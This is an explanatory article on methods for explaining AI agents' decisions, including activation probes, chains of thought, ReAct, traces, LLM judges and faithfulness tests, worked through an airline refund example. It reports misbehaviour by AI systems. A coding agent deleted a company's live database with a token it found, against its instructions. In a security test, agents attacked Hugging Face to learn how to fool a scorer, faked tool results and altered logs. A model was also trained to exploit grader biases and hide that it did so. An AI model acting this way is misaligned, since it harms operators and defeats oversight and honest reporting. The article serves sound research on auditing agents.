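An airline could use the same idea. If a probe predicts a refusal with 95% confidence before the agent has asked why the passenger wants to cancel, her reason probably has little influence on the decision, however carefully the agent discusses it afterwards. The developers could check by changing her reason to a covered one and seeing whether the agent still refuses.

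### What a developer can do today

A developer's options depend on whether she can run the model herself. A company that offers its model only through an API, a connection for sending requests over the internet, typically returns the model's text but not its activations.

| Task | Open-weight model | Model behind an API |
|---|---|---|
| Look for a known concept | Train a probe | Have another model search the text for it |
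| Look for unexpected concepts | Use the J-lens or a sparse autoencoder | Read the text |
| Test a suspected cause | Exchange or remove a direction and run the model again | Change the input and run the model again |
| Find out when the model settled on an answer | Use a probe or force an early answer | Force an early answer, if the API shows the reasoning and lets her cut it short |

A developer using an open-weight model can start with the J-lens, which takes little compute. Anthropic has released code for it, and the website Neuronpedia has a demonstration on open-weight models. Nanda found that ten prompts of 128 tokens seem to be enough to build the tables, and each reading then takes one matrix multiplication per layer. If "angry" keeps appearing in the readings when a refund agent makes a decision, the developer can remove that word's direction and see whether the decisions change.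 She should also remove a random direction of the same strength for comparison, since any disturbance might change some decisions.

Probes can also save money. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95%, the model kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU and wrote 68% fewer tokens.

A developer who can access a model only through an API is limited to methods that use its inputs and the text it produces. She can rerun the model many times from the same point to see which steps change the outcome, but Boppana and colleagues warn that this can take too much compute for very large models or long chains of thought. She could study an open-weight model instead, but its activations wouldn't explain the decisions of the model she uses. Outsiders have to rely on what Anthropic publishes about Claude's activations.

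### Labels, gaps and long runs

Critics object that the names of these concepts are human guesses. The J-lens supplies its own words, but a reader still has to interpret them. "Fake" appeared when Opus 4.6 planned a fabrication and also when Opus 4.5 read search results fabricated by somebody else, so an auditor searching for the word would find both a deceptive agent and one alert to deception. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a list such as "spider, legs, eight" doesn't show how the concepts relate to one another. Interventions are the best reply to the critics. If intervening with a direction changes the answer from 8 legs to 6, that is some evidence that the direction represents "ant". But Nanda expects errors in the directions to matter more in interventions than in reading.

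The J-lens also gives only partial coverage. Its directions account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations, and it can name only concepts that fit in a single token. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a well-practised misbehaviour might bypass these directions altogether, as writing Spanish did. This might happen in an agent that handles thousands of similar refunds, if its training made the decision routine. A reading without suspicious words is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

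The usual reply is that an incomplete tool can still reveal things nobody would have thought to look for. In one test, researchers had trained a model to cater to known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-lens readings even when it was asked to multiply 17 by 23. Nanda thinks the J-lens will be better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them, and expects many false alarms.

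The most serious limitation for agents may be that these tools mostly explain one step at a time. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue that methods developed for static models fall short when decisions build on one another over time. Agentic systems also include stored memories, tools and other agents, which are outside any one network. The probes in *Reasoning Theater* do follow an answer through a whole chain of thought, but only for questions with four fixed options.

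Applying the J-lens to every token of a long run produces thousands of word lists for someone to review. Nanda suggests giving the top ten words at each token to a language model and asking it to look for anything odd. Even then, an accurate reading at the refund agent's final refusal wouldn't show that the agent had opened the wrong booking several steps earlier.

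## Agents that explain themselves in words

An agent built on a language model can also give its reasons in sentences, whereas somebody has to interpret the words that a tool finds in an agent's activations. This takes little extra work, because the model that decides about refunds can write the explanation too. A passenger can read it without training and ask follow-up questions in her own words. However, a model that writes well can produce a plausible reason for almost any decision.

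### Before the decision, after it, or in place of the original

People use "the agent's reasoning" for three different texts. The table shows what each might contain for the refused passenger (the wording is invented).

| Text | Who writes it, and when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The agent, before it decides | "Booked 30 hours ago, so rule 1 fails. Flight operating. Insured, but only for health or weather, and she wrote 'change of plans'. It was a cheap ticket anyway. Refuse." |
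| Rationale | The agent, after it decides | "I'm sorry, but your insurance does not cover a change of plans." |
| Summary | Usually another model, from the chain of thought | "Checked the booking against the refund rules and found that none applied." |

A chain of thought can influence the decision because the text the model has already written becomes part of its input as it continues. A rationale is written after the decision it explains, so it can't influence that decision, but it stays in the conversation and may affect what the agent does next. Some companies that sell access to models show a summary instead of the chain of thought itself.

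Only the chain of thought mentions the cheap ticket, which the rules don't allow the agent to consider. The other two texts are accurate but incomplete, and a developer who sees only the summary can't tell whether the agent thought about the price. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-explanation" for both chains of thought and rationales. The shared term is convenient, but evidence about one may not apply to the other.

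### Borrowed reasons for a frog

Researchers generated rationales for agents before language models could write them unaided. *Rationalization* (2017) describes a network that produced English translations of moves in *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. The network learned from sentences generated by a hand-written grammar that imitated the comments of 12 players.

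In *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues replaced the grammar with players' own explanations. The game paused for ten seconds after each move while the player explained it aloud. Software transcribed the explanation, and the player could correct the transcript. A network then learned to produce similar explanations from the state of the board, the frog's position, the last move and the number of lives left.

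The researchers trained one version on the squares around the frog and another on the whole board. For a move to the right, the first version's explanation was that there were cars to the left and in front. The second's was that a more central position would leave more time to react. Both are good reasons, but they came from people, while an agent that learned *Frogger* by trial and error chooses its moves by comparing estimates of future reward. Explanations from a version that uses the whole board can also mention a truck that the agent has no information about.

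Ehsan and colleagues define a rationale as a justification based on how a human would think, and state that it need not reveal how the agent decided. They recommend other methods for people who need a more technical explanation. Language models also learned to explain from human writing, so their rationales may likewise reflect how a human would justify a decision, even though one model now both decides and explains.

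### Thinking between actions

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, had a language model write its thoughts between actions instead of explaining them afterwards. In the refund case, one loop would go like this:

1. Thought: the agent writes that rule 1 depends on when the passenger booked, so it needs the reservation.
2. Tool call: it sends the reservation number to the lookup tool.
3. Observation: the tool returns a booking time 30 hours ago and a record of insurance.
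4. Next thought: the agent writes that rule 1 fails and that the insurance matters only if it covers her reason, so it should ask why she wants to cancel.

Formally, if $A$ is the set of actions the agent can take and $L$ is the set of all texts, a ReAct agent chooses from $A \cup L$. A text from $L$ changes nothing outside the agent and brings back no observation. It only extends the context $c_t$, the record of everything so far, on which the next choice depends:

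$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, \text{thought}).$$

Yao and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, with tasks such as finding a sheet of paper and examining it under a lamp. They gave Google's PaLM-540B model a few examples of people's solutions, with or without written thoughts. In the best of six trials, it completed 71% of 134 new games with thoughts and 45% without. Even the worst trial with thoughts reached 48%. Without thoughts, the model often lost track of the situation. In one game, it kept acting as if there were a pepper shaker in a sink.

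A person can also edit a thought in the middle of a run, and the agent continues from the corrected version. If an employee changes "her reason is not covered" to "her reason is covered" and the agent then grants the refund, the employee has evidence that the agent uses the thoughts it writes.

This leads to one of the two main arguments for trusting an agent's words, which is that on a hard enough task the model has to do part of its computation in the text. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it may be unable to finish a long calculation before it has to write something. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can read the result back and continue. Boppana and colleagues' results fit this argument, since DeepSeek-R1's answer could be decoded early from its activations on recall questions but not on hard ones.

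Even when a model needs the thoughts it writes, they may help for some reason other than the advice in them. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models did as well or better on ALFWorld when the guidance in their examples was weaker or irrelevant. GPT models also did better when the examples did not alternate thoughts with actions. The models tested in both papers are now old, so neither paper shows how much current agents depend on their written thoughts.

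The argument is also weakest for simple decisions. A current model can probably apply the refund rules without writing anything down. Its chain of thought might still be accurate, but the task is not hard enough to be evidence of that.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes what happened, largely from the account of the founder, Jer Crane. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working in a test version of the software. When it ran into a problem with a credential, it tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It used an access token that it had found in an unrelated file. The volume was tied to the live database, and the deletion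 erased the backups too. All this took nine seconds. (Railway later restored the data.)

When Crane asked the agent to explain, it answered that it had guessed instead of checking and had run a destructive command that nobody asked for, without first understanding it. In the longer version in Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession*, the agent also quoted its instructions never to guess and never to run destructive commands unless the user explicitly requested them. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reports that Crane confirmed these were consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's rules.

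The agent therefore seems to have identified the broken instructions correctly. But "I guessed" doesn't explain why an instruction not to guess had no effect. A co-founder of the security company Mondoo makes this objection in TechRadar's *AI needs to show its work before it can fix vulnerabilities*. His company has an interest in the subject, but the objection is still valid.

The agent's most specific claim is that it assumed the deletion would affect only the test version. This could well be true, but the agent wrote it after the deletion, in answer to a question from an upset customer. Another model with the same instructions and log of commands could have written much the same confession without having deleted anything. Anything the agent wrote before the deletion would be better evidence. Developers could also repeat the task many times on a copy of the system, changing the instructions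 or removing the token, to see what makes the deletion more or less likely.

The confession could also have led an investigator to blame the agent alone. Ta Nea's *Αδιανόητο* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive pointed to a token with full permissions and an old interface that deleted data without the usual delay. The passages of the confession that Gizmodo quotes mention neither. Gizmodo's writer doubts that a chatbot that has just helped cause a serious mistake can divide the blame for it. Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, adds that Crane's story relies heavily on the agent's diagnosis, and so isn't wholly reliable. Some useful repairs don't depend on knowing the agent's reasons. For example, Railway now requires confirmation before a deletion.

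### Asking for a better account

Developers can ask for the account before the action and make the agent fill in fixed fields. For the refund, such a decision record might look like this:

| Rule | Fact | Evidence | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Booked 30 hours ago | Reservation lookup | No |
| 2 | Flight operating | Flight status lookup | No |
| 3 | Insured; reason is a change of plans | Reservation lookup; passenger's second message | No |

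Readers will notice an empty row more easily than a rule missing from a paragraph. A simple program can check that each source cited in the third column exists and contains the fact beside it. If the faulty agent that never checks insurance had to complete this record, it would either leave the last row blank or make up an entry, and the stored log could show that the lookup never happened.

The Mondoo executive proposes a similar approach for agents that repair security flaws. The agent would have to name the flaw, list the affected systems, give evidence that an attacker could exploit the flaw, and write out the exact commands it intends to run. A person would review this plan before the agent acted.

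A correct record doesn't prove that the agent used it. The agent could fill in every row accurately but refuse because the ticket was cheap. The airline can rule this out by having ordinary code calculate the decision from the last column, much as developers do when they put a language model in front of a solver. Asking for the record may also change the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that prompting a model to explain itself can affect its accuracy, so developers should test the agent with the record switched on.

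Follow-up questions are most useful when a developer can check the answer. If an agent refuses a passenger a refund, the developer can ask whether it would have granted the refund if she had been ill, then run that case to see whether the prediction was right. Asking why it refused is likely to produce another rationale. The wording matters because language models tend to agree with the people they are talking to. An agent might agree that it refused because the passenger was rude, but it might also agree if told that her rudeness made no difference. Asking several fresh copies of the agent the same neutral question at least shows whether the answer is stable.

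### Training a model to report what influenced it

Developers can also train a model to explain its decisions more accurately. Correct explanations to train on are hard to find, because the true reason for a decision depends on the model that made it.

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) used an attribution method to construct one-word explanations that were likely to be faithful, then trained models on them. This improved faithfulness on three classification tasks and in three styles of explanation, with signs of improvement on tasks the models hadn't trained on. But a model that learns from attributions may also learn any errors in them.

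In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) experiment on the model's own decisions instead of using attribution. One example concerns Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report.

1. The model says why Jordan did this. Suppose it answers "to be helpful".
2. A program inserts a word, so that Jordan *secretly* stayed late, and the model answers again. If it now answers "to take credit", the word influenced the decision.
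3. The model explains its second answer.
4. A program checks whether the explanation mentions the inserted word.

Write $I$ for "the word influenced the decision" and $M$ for "the explanation mentions the word". The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } M \text{ and } I \text{ are both true or both false}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The word was influential in half of the examples, so a model that always or never mentioned it would earn only half of the possible reward. For a refund agent, the inserted text might be "I'm furious". The agent would earn the reward for mentioning the passenger's anger only when the anger changed its decision.

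The researchers measured the correlation between whether a word influenced the model and whether the model mentioned it, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they always match. For randomly inserted words, the correlation rose from near zero to 0.536 in Llama3.1-8B and 0.404 in Qwen3-8B, two small open-weight models. If influential and uninfluential words were equally common and the models made mistakes equally often on both, they would correctly mention or omit a word in about 77% and 70% of cases, compared with 50% by guessing.

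In a separate experiment, models learned only to answer yes or no when asked whether a word had changed their decision. They became fairly good at this, with correlations of 0.537 and 0.552. But when they had to explain their decisions, they often wrote that the word had made no difference. Detecting an influence and reporting it seem to be separate skills, at least in these models, so developers who want accurate explanations may have to reward the explanations themselves.

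These results are promising, but the test was narrow. The word check could miss a paraphrase, the explanations became shorter, and the researchers did not measure whether the models got worse at the tasks. They also labelled the influential words before training and did not update the labels as the models changed. They acknowledge that the scores may have risen partly because the models' decisions drifted toward the old labels. Training could likewise make an airline agent's explanations match its decisions by changing whom it refuses.

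### What a model might know about itself

The other main argument for trusting self-explanations is that a model may have access to information about itself that an outside observer lacks, which researchers call privileged access. The observer sees only the agent's inputs and outputs, but the explanation comes from the same network that made the decision, and sometimes draws on the same activations.

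*Introspective Coupling* (2026) offers some evidence that models' explanations can track their own behaviour. The researchers trained models to predict, without first writing a chain of thought, how their behaviour would change if the input were different. The models' behaviour shifted during training while the training answers stayed fixed, yet their explanations followed the new behaviour. If the models had only memorised the training answers, their explanations should have continued to match the old behaviour.

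Herrewijnen and colleagues disagree. They argue that a model writes an explanation by the same process as any other text, without information about how it reached its earlier answer, so the explanation is unlikely to come from real introspection. A fair test would give a second model the same examples of the agent's behaviour and ask both to predict what the agent will do in new cases. If the second model does equally well, the agent's predictions could come from studying its behaviour, which anyone can do. Even if the agent predicts better, privileged access would only mean that it can give a better account, not that it will, since the models that learned to detect an influence then denied it.

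### Explanations that people can act on

*From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper from July 2026, proposes judging self-explanations by their actionability, meaning whether they help people make better-informed decisions and take effective action. It describes self-explanations as very plausible and potentially very useful, but of doubtful faithfulness. Usefulness doesn't replace faithfulness in this proposal, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Faithfulness isn't enough either, since a true account may be too technical to help.

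They propose using a more faithful method to explain the decision and a language model to put that explanation into plain words for someone without technical training. The model can add or omit causes, so they recommend restricting its output to a fixed format and verifying it. They also propose using models to supply arguments. For example, a model could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the choice to the doctor. They also suggest having several models argue for different views before a person decides.

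Faithfulness matters more for some of these uses than for others. Suppose the refund agent recommends refusing our passenger a refund, explaining that 30 hours have passed and her insurance excludes a change of plans. An employee who has to approve the refusal can check both facts and the rules. If they support the refusal, the employee can approve it even if the agent's real reason was the price of the ticket, because the employee is judging the argument on its merits.

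The passenger, however, needs to know the real cause of the refusal. If she later falls ill, she may pay a doctor for a certificate because of the explanation, and the faulty agent may still refuse her. A developer also needs the real cause to repair the agent, as would an auditor who suspects that it treats cheap tickets differently.

The position paper sets a condition for them that is hard to verify. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for self-explanations, partly because a model's answers vary between runs and a comma can change them. They propose no replacement test and report no experiments. They accept that self-explanations alone are insufficient when an agent makes high-stakes decisions without human oversight, and call for stronger guarantees of reliability and monitoring in such cases.

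## Records of what the agent did

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database gave its reasons in a confession that nobody could verify. The commands it sent are better evidence, because ordinary software can record commands as the agent sends them, whatever the agent writes later. Some researchers conclude that a checked record is the most useful explanation of a long run. A developer needs the record to find the mistake, which often comes several steps before the result that someone complains about. A record also gives the passenger specific facts to dispute, such as the time of her booking.

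People who hold this view still want the agent's written reasoning. Chaduvula and colleagues call it necessary but insufficient, and want the record to link each stated intention to the action that followed, the tool's result and the change in the agent's state, so that a reader can see where the agent's actions differed from what it wrote.

### What a trace has to store

Once a developer connects a tracing tool to the agent's program, it automatically stores each call to the language model and each tool call as a separate entry. Redpanda's *See What Your Agent Did*, the documentation for one such tool, describes records that also include delays, errors and the number of tokens used. These records are enough to find a slow or broken tool, but not to explain a decision.

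| What the trace stores | In the refund case | What it lets an investigator check |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The passenger's messages, word for word | Whether the agent misread her reason |
| The options available | Look up a booking, cancel it, issue a refund, pass the case to an employee | Whether the agent could have done something else |
| Tool arguments and results | The reservation number sent, and the booking time and insurance returned | Whether the agent opened the right booking |
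| Changes of state | The agent's notes after each step, and the booking before and after the run | Whether the agent carried a wrong fact forward, or changed something it shouldn't have |
| Approvals | Who approved the refusal, when, and what she saw | Whether anyone really reviewed it |

The options available to the agent are easy to forget, because an option it doesn't take leaves no entry of its own. If the trace doesn't list them, an investigator can't tell whether the agent decided against passing the case to an employee or had no way to do so.

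A complete trace also contains details that passengers may not want an airline to keep, such as an account of an illness. Redpanda's tool has a setting that records only metadata, which keeps the structure of a conversation but not its content. An investigator could then see that the agent had looked up a booking, but not which one. The airline has to decide whether to use this setting before anything goes wrong, because nobody can recover content that the tool never stored.

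### Reading thousands of traces

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, usually reports how often an agent completes its tasks. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* warns that these averages can hide important differences. AISI's tests also produce thousands of transcripts, each equivalent to dozens of pages. According to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, a single transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, so people can't read them all.

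Transluce, an AI research organisation, makes Docent, a tool that uses language models to search transcripts for a behaviour that a developer describes. An LLM judge, a language model that grades other systems' work, reads each transcript and reports whether the behaviour occurs. Docent also groups similar findings. Transluce also provides tools for turning a vague word such as "cheating" into a detailed procedure for the judge, and for recording people's verdicts on particular runs. For the refund agent, "loses track of the booking" might become "Does the agent rely on a fact that contradicts the most recent tool result? If so, quote both." A person can check the quotations in a minute without reading the rest of the transcript.

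Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* describes a similar tool that accepts records from several tracing products, including LangSmith and Arize Phoenix. The tool can also compare the judge's answers with examples that people have labelled.

*3b1b Talent*, by 3Blue1Brown, includes an example of what such tools can find. GPT-5.1 Codex, a coding model, scored 6.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor on the Terminal-Bench benchmark. Using Docent, Transluce found that the newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for the older one, and concluded that time-outs rather than weaker ability caused the drop. This explanation is useful because it can be tested by running both models again with a longer time limit to see whether the gap closes.

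### The Minimal Explanation Packet

A full trace is too long to give to a passenger, and a short summary gives her no way to check it. Chaduvula and colleagues propose a Minimal Explanation Packet, which combines three things: an explanation that a person can read (the "artifact"), the evidence behind it, and verification signals that indicate how far to trust it. For the refused passenger, the packet might look like this (the check results are invented):

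| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Explanation | Refund refused. You booked 30 hours before asking to cancel, the flight is operating, and your insurance does not cover a change of plans. |
| Evidence | The passenger's message giving her reason; the reservation lookup, with the number sent and the booking time and insurance returned; the flight-status lookup; the insurance terms; the version of the refund rules in force; the unchanged booking |
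| Verification signals | The reservation number in the lookup matches the one she gave. An LLM judge found no loss of state. In ten repeats from the same stored facts, the agent refused each time. In ten repeats with "illness" as the reason, it granted the refund each time. |

This resembles the decision record the agent could fill in itself, but here the tracing tool supplies the evidence and other programs run the checks. The last check is the most informative because the faulty agent that never looks at insurance could produce the same explanation, with the same evidence beside it, and fail only that check.

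*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller version of the packet. It adds a summary of the plan with the alternatives the agent rejected, any safety rules the run triggered, measured differences in treatment between groups of people, digital signatures, and an estimate of the energy used. It also includes hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file. If anyone later alters the file, its hash will almost certainly no longer match.

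Raza and colleagues also propose that software should check the packet before releasing the decision. It would hold the decision back if a signature is missing, a hash doesn't match, the actions differ too much from the plan, or the difference between groups is too large. A failed check would alert a person and reverse what the agent did. They have not tested this in a deployed system, and parts of it would need more work. For example, the airline would have to calculate the difference between groups from many decisions, because a single refusal can't reveal unequal treatment. A matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the record since the software calculated the hash, not that the agent opened the right booking.

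### What an LLM judge found in 83 runs

In the February 2026 study described earlier, Chaduvula and colleagues, mainly at the Vector Institute in Toronto, used GPT-5 as a judge, through Docent, to look for six kinds of violation in agents' traces. The agents ran on OpenAI's o4-mini for the 50 airline tasks and on GPT-4.1 for the 33 web tasks. The full airline results were as follows.

| Criterion | Flagged in failed runs | Flagged in successful runs | Success rate if flagged | Success rate if not flagged |
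|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps consistent track of the state | 52.6% | 19.4% | 37.5% | 73.5% |
| Acts in line with the goal | 63.2% | 41.9% | 52.0% | 72.0% |
| Follows a coherent plan | 21.1% | 12.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| Notices errors and recovers | 68.4% | 67.7% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| Chooses the right tool | 26.3% | 29.0% | 64.3% | 61.1% |
| Uses tools correctly | 31.6% | 45.2% | 70.0% | 56.7% |

Losing track of the state had the strongest association with failure. According to the abstract, it "reduces success probability by 49%", which is the relative drop from 73.5% to 37.5%, or 36 percentage points. "Reduces" is too strong, because a complicated request might make the agent lose track and also make it fail for another reason.

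The sample is small and the counts are inconsistent. The percentages fit 31 successes and 19 failures, but the paper's summary gives 28 and 22, and moving three runs between groups could change the percentages noticeably. If 31 and 19 are right, Fisher's exact test gives about a 3% probability that a difference in lost state this large would arise by chance. With six criteria, though, the chance that at least one would show such a difference is nearer 15%, if they are independent.

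A flag also doesn't necessarily explain why a run failed. The judge flagged poor error recovery in about two-thirds of both successful and failed runs. It flagged incorrect tool use more often in successful runs, perhaps because those agents made small mistakes and then corrected them.

On the web tasks, the judge flagged a wrong choice of tool in 15 of the 31 failed runs and in neither of the two successful ones. Chaduvula and colleagues treat this kind of mistake as decisive. But if tool choice had nothing to do with success, both successful runs would still avoid the flag by chance about 29% of the time.

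The researchers used a logistic regression, a small model that adds up weighted inputs, to predict success from the six flags, and applied the attribution method SHAP to measure how much each flag contributed to the predictions. Acting in line with the goal ranked first, with an average size of 0.473, followed by keeping track of the state (0.422) and using tools correctly (0.415). The other three were at 0.122 or below. These averages don't show whether a flag makes success more or less likely, so a developer who read the ranking as a list of causes might spend her time on tool mistakes that the agent usually recovers from.

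The formula shows why SHAP couldn't find the fault in a particular run. For a model of this kind, the SHAP value of flag $i$ is

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(f_i - \bar f_i),$$

where $w_i$ is the flag's weight, $f_i$ is 1 if the judge flagged this run and 0 if it didn't, and $\bar f_i$ is the share of all runs that it flagged. The judge flagged lost state in 16 of the 50 runs, so $\bar f_i$ is 0.32. If the weight were −1, each of those 16 runs would get −0.68. That number would be the same for an agent that opened the wrong booking at step 3 and for one that forgot a date at step 12, because the six flags contain no information about steps.

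A trace does contain that information, but the published results are totals for each criterion, so they don't show how well the judge used it. Chaduvula and colleagues don't report whether the judge identified the right step in any given run, and they list the reliability of automated judges among the open problems.

### When several agents share a decision

Suppose an airline divides its refund work between two agents, one that reads passengers' messages and one that applies the rules. A passenger writes that she has changed her plans because she broke her leg. The first agent summarises this as "change of plans", and the second correctly refuses a refund for a change of plans. The second agent's trace contains no mistake, and the first agent's contains a careless summary but no decision about a refund. Explaining the refusal requires both traces, because the second agent relied on the first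 agent's summary.

Zhu and colleagues warn that small early errors like this can spread through every task that depends on them. Raza and colleagues suggest giving each agent its own packet and linking the packets in a provenance graph, a diagram that connects each result to the agents, tools and earlier results that produced it. An investigator could start at "refused", follow the link to "change of plans", and reach the message about the broken leg. This works only if the system also stores the messages between agents.

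*Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning* (Bandara, Hewa and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses several models to make disagreement visible. Each model gets the same input and works without seeing the others' answers. The system keeps every answer, and a separate reasoning agent combines them into one decision. If two models refused the refund and a third would have granted it because of the broken leg, an employee could see which point was in dispute. When Bandara and colleagues used this design to write news podcasts, they reported fewer made-up statements than with a single model.

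Their evidence comes from their own case studies. The design also doesn't explain why the reasoning agent, itself a language model, chose one answer over another. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, since models trained on similar text may make the same mistake.

### What records showed about motive

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a security test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 exchanged messages on an improvised board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why. Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood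 Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought.

METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many agents had decided that their tasks were impossible, and within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking in. They held the flags back because they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that got its flag the wrong way. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that learning how to fool the scorer was also the most common reason for the attack in the agents' chains of thought. Other agents wanted solutions to particular tasks, or shared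 infrastructure and credentials.

As METR understands it, the scorer the agents feared didn't exist. OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had got its flag, so the agents could have submitted the ones they had and passed. Their effort would look pointless to someone who had only a list of their actions and an accurate description of the test. It makes sense only if they believed the scorer was real, and the investigators could find that belief because the records included what the agents wrote to themselves and to one another. The agents' behaviour supports this account too. They warned newcomers not to look at the flags, which would have been odd unless they thought that having seen one would count against them.

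The records also show that agents in similar circumstances didn't all make the same decision. A comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes the reasoning of one agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

However, at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained tool results that agents had faked. The fakes that METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but it can't rule out subtler ones. Agents also changed logs stored where they were working, but this didn't affect the transcripts, which OpenAI's system kept elsewhere. An airline should likewise store its traces where the refund agent can't write to them. The agents showed little interest in altering their chains of thought, apparently because they thought the scorer wouldn't read them. This is some reason to treat the chains of thought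 as evidence of motive, though even an honest one can omit what drove a decision.

The investigators couldn't read millions of words in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. The model missed data, invented differences between datasets and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. It once described a malicious act without making clear that it was deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and METR says it can't rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. A Docent user who asks one language model to judge another faces a milder version of the same problem.

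OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. OpenAI and METR agreed on the investigation's seven questions, one of which METR added at OpenAI's request. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The comment that quotes the refusing agent calls the terms extremely restrictive and argues that investigators should have the same access and editorial independence as those who examine transport accidents.

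### What happened, and why

A bare list of actions shows what an agent did but not why. If the log also includes everything the agent received, it can rule out some reasons. For example, if an agent refused to refund a ticket and no message, instruction or tool result mentioned the price, it can't have refused because the ticket was cheap. If the price did appear, the log doesn't show whether that was the reason.

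A developer can then use the log to restore the run to the step before the refusal, remove the price, and let the agent continue. She repeats this enough times to separate a real effect from ordinary variation. If the refusals stop, the price mattered. Chaduvula and colleagues note that Docent offers only limited support for such experiments, so she would probably have to build the setup herself. She would also need access to the same model. OpenAI deactivated the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack after the incident, so METR couldn't run it. The investigators could study what those agents wrote and did, but they couldn't change one belief and see whether the agents still attacked.

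Logs and repeat runs cannot show how the agent came to behave that way. One researcher told METR that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers on the board. Testing that idea was outside the scope of the investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. Those investigators would need records of how the company trained the model, which a trace of an agent's run does not contain.

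## Whether explanations are true to the decision

Nobody can look up an agent's real reason and compare an explanation with it, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They change the agent or its input in a known way and see whether the explanation changes as it should, or they check whether someone who has read the explanation can predict the agent's other decisions. Readable procedures and stored records need less testing than other explanations because part of their content is true by construction.

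### What needs no experiment

If an agent decides refunds using three if-statements and explains a refusal by quoting the conditions that failed, the explanation is guaranteed to show correctly how the refusal followed from the facts. The guarantee doesn't cover how the agent got those facts or why the rules are good.

Whether an explanation is true to the decision also depends on whether the readable procedure is the one that decides. An airline could publish a decision tree while a neural network makes the decisions. An auditor can test for this without seeing any code by running past cases through the published tree. If the facts in those cases are complete and correct, a single mismatch proves that something other than the tree decided. Even if every result matches, a network could still be making the decisions, because it may differ from the tree only in a rare case, as with the faulty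 agent that never checks insurance.

A trace that the agent can't alter is a reliable record of which messages and tool calls occurred, but any claim about the agent's reasons comes from somebody's interpretation of it. Explanations from programs outside the agent, from readings of activations and from the agent's own words are all claims about an opaque network, so their supporters have to show by experiment that they are true.

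### Saliency maps and random networks

A saliency map is an attribution for an image. It highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed a minimum requirement for such maps. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that explains the network should change when someone replaces the weights with random numbers. The paper illustrates this with

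$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2,$$

where a simple attribution is the pair of weights $(w_1, w_2)$. If the weights are 3 and 1, the first input counts three times as much as the second. If random weights of −1 and 2 replace them, the attribution has to change.

The researchers randomised the layers of real networks cumulatively, until nothing learned remained, and also one at a time. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Some maps barely changed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, do not depend on the network's weights or its training data. A method that simply traces outlines would produce a convincing map of a bird even for a network that had learned nothing about birds.

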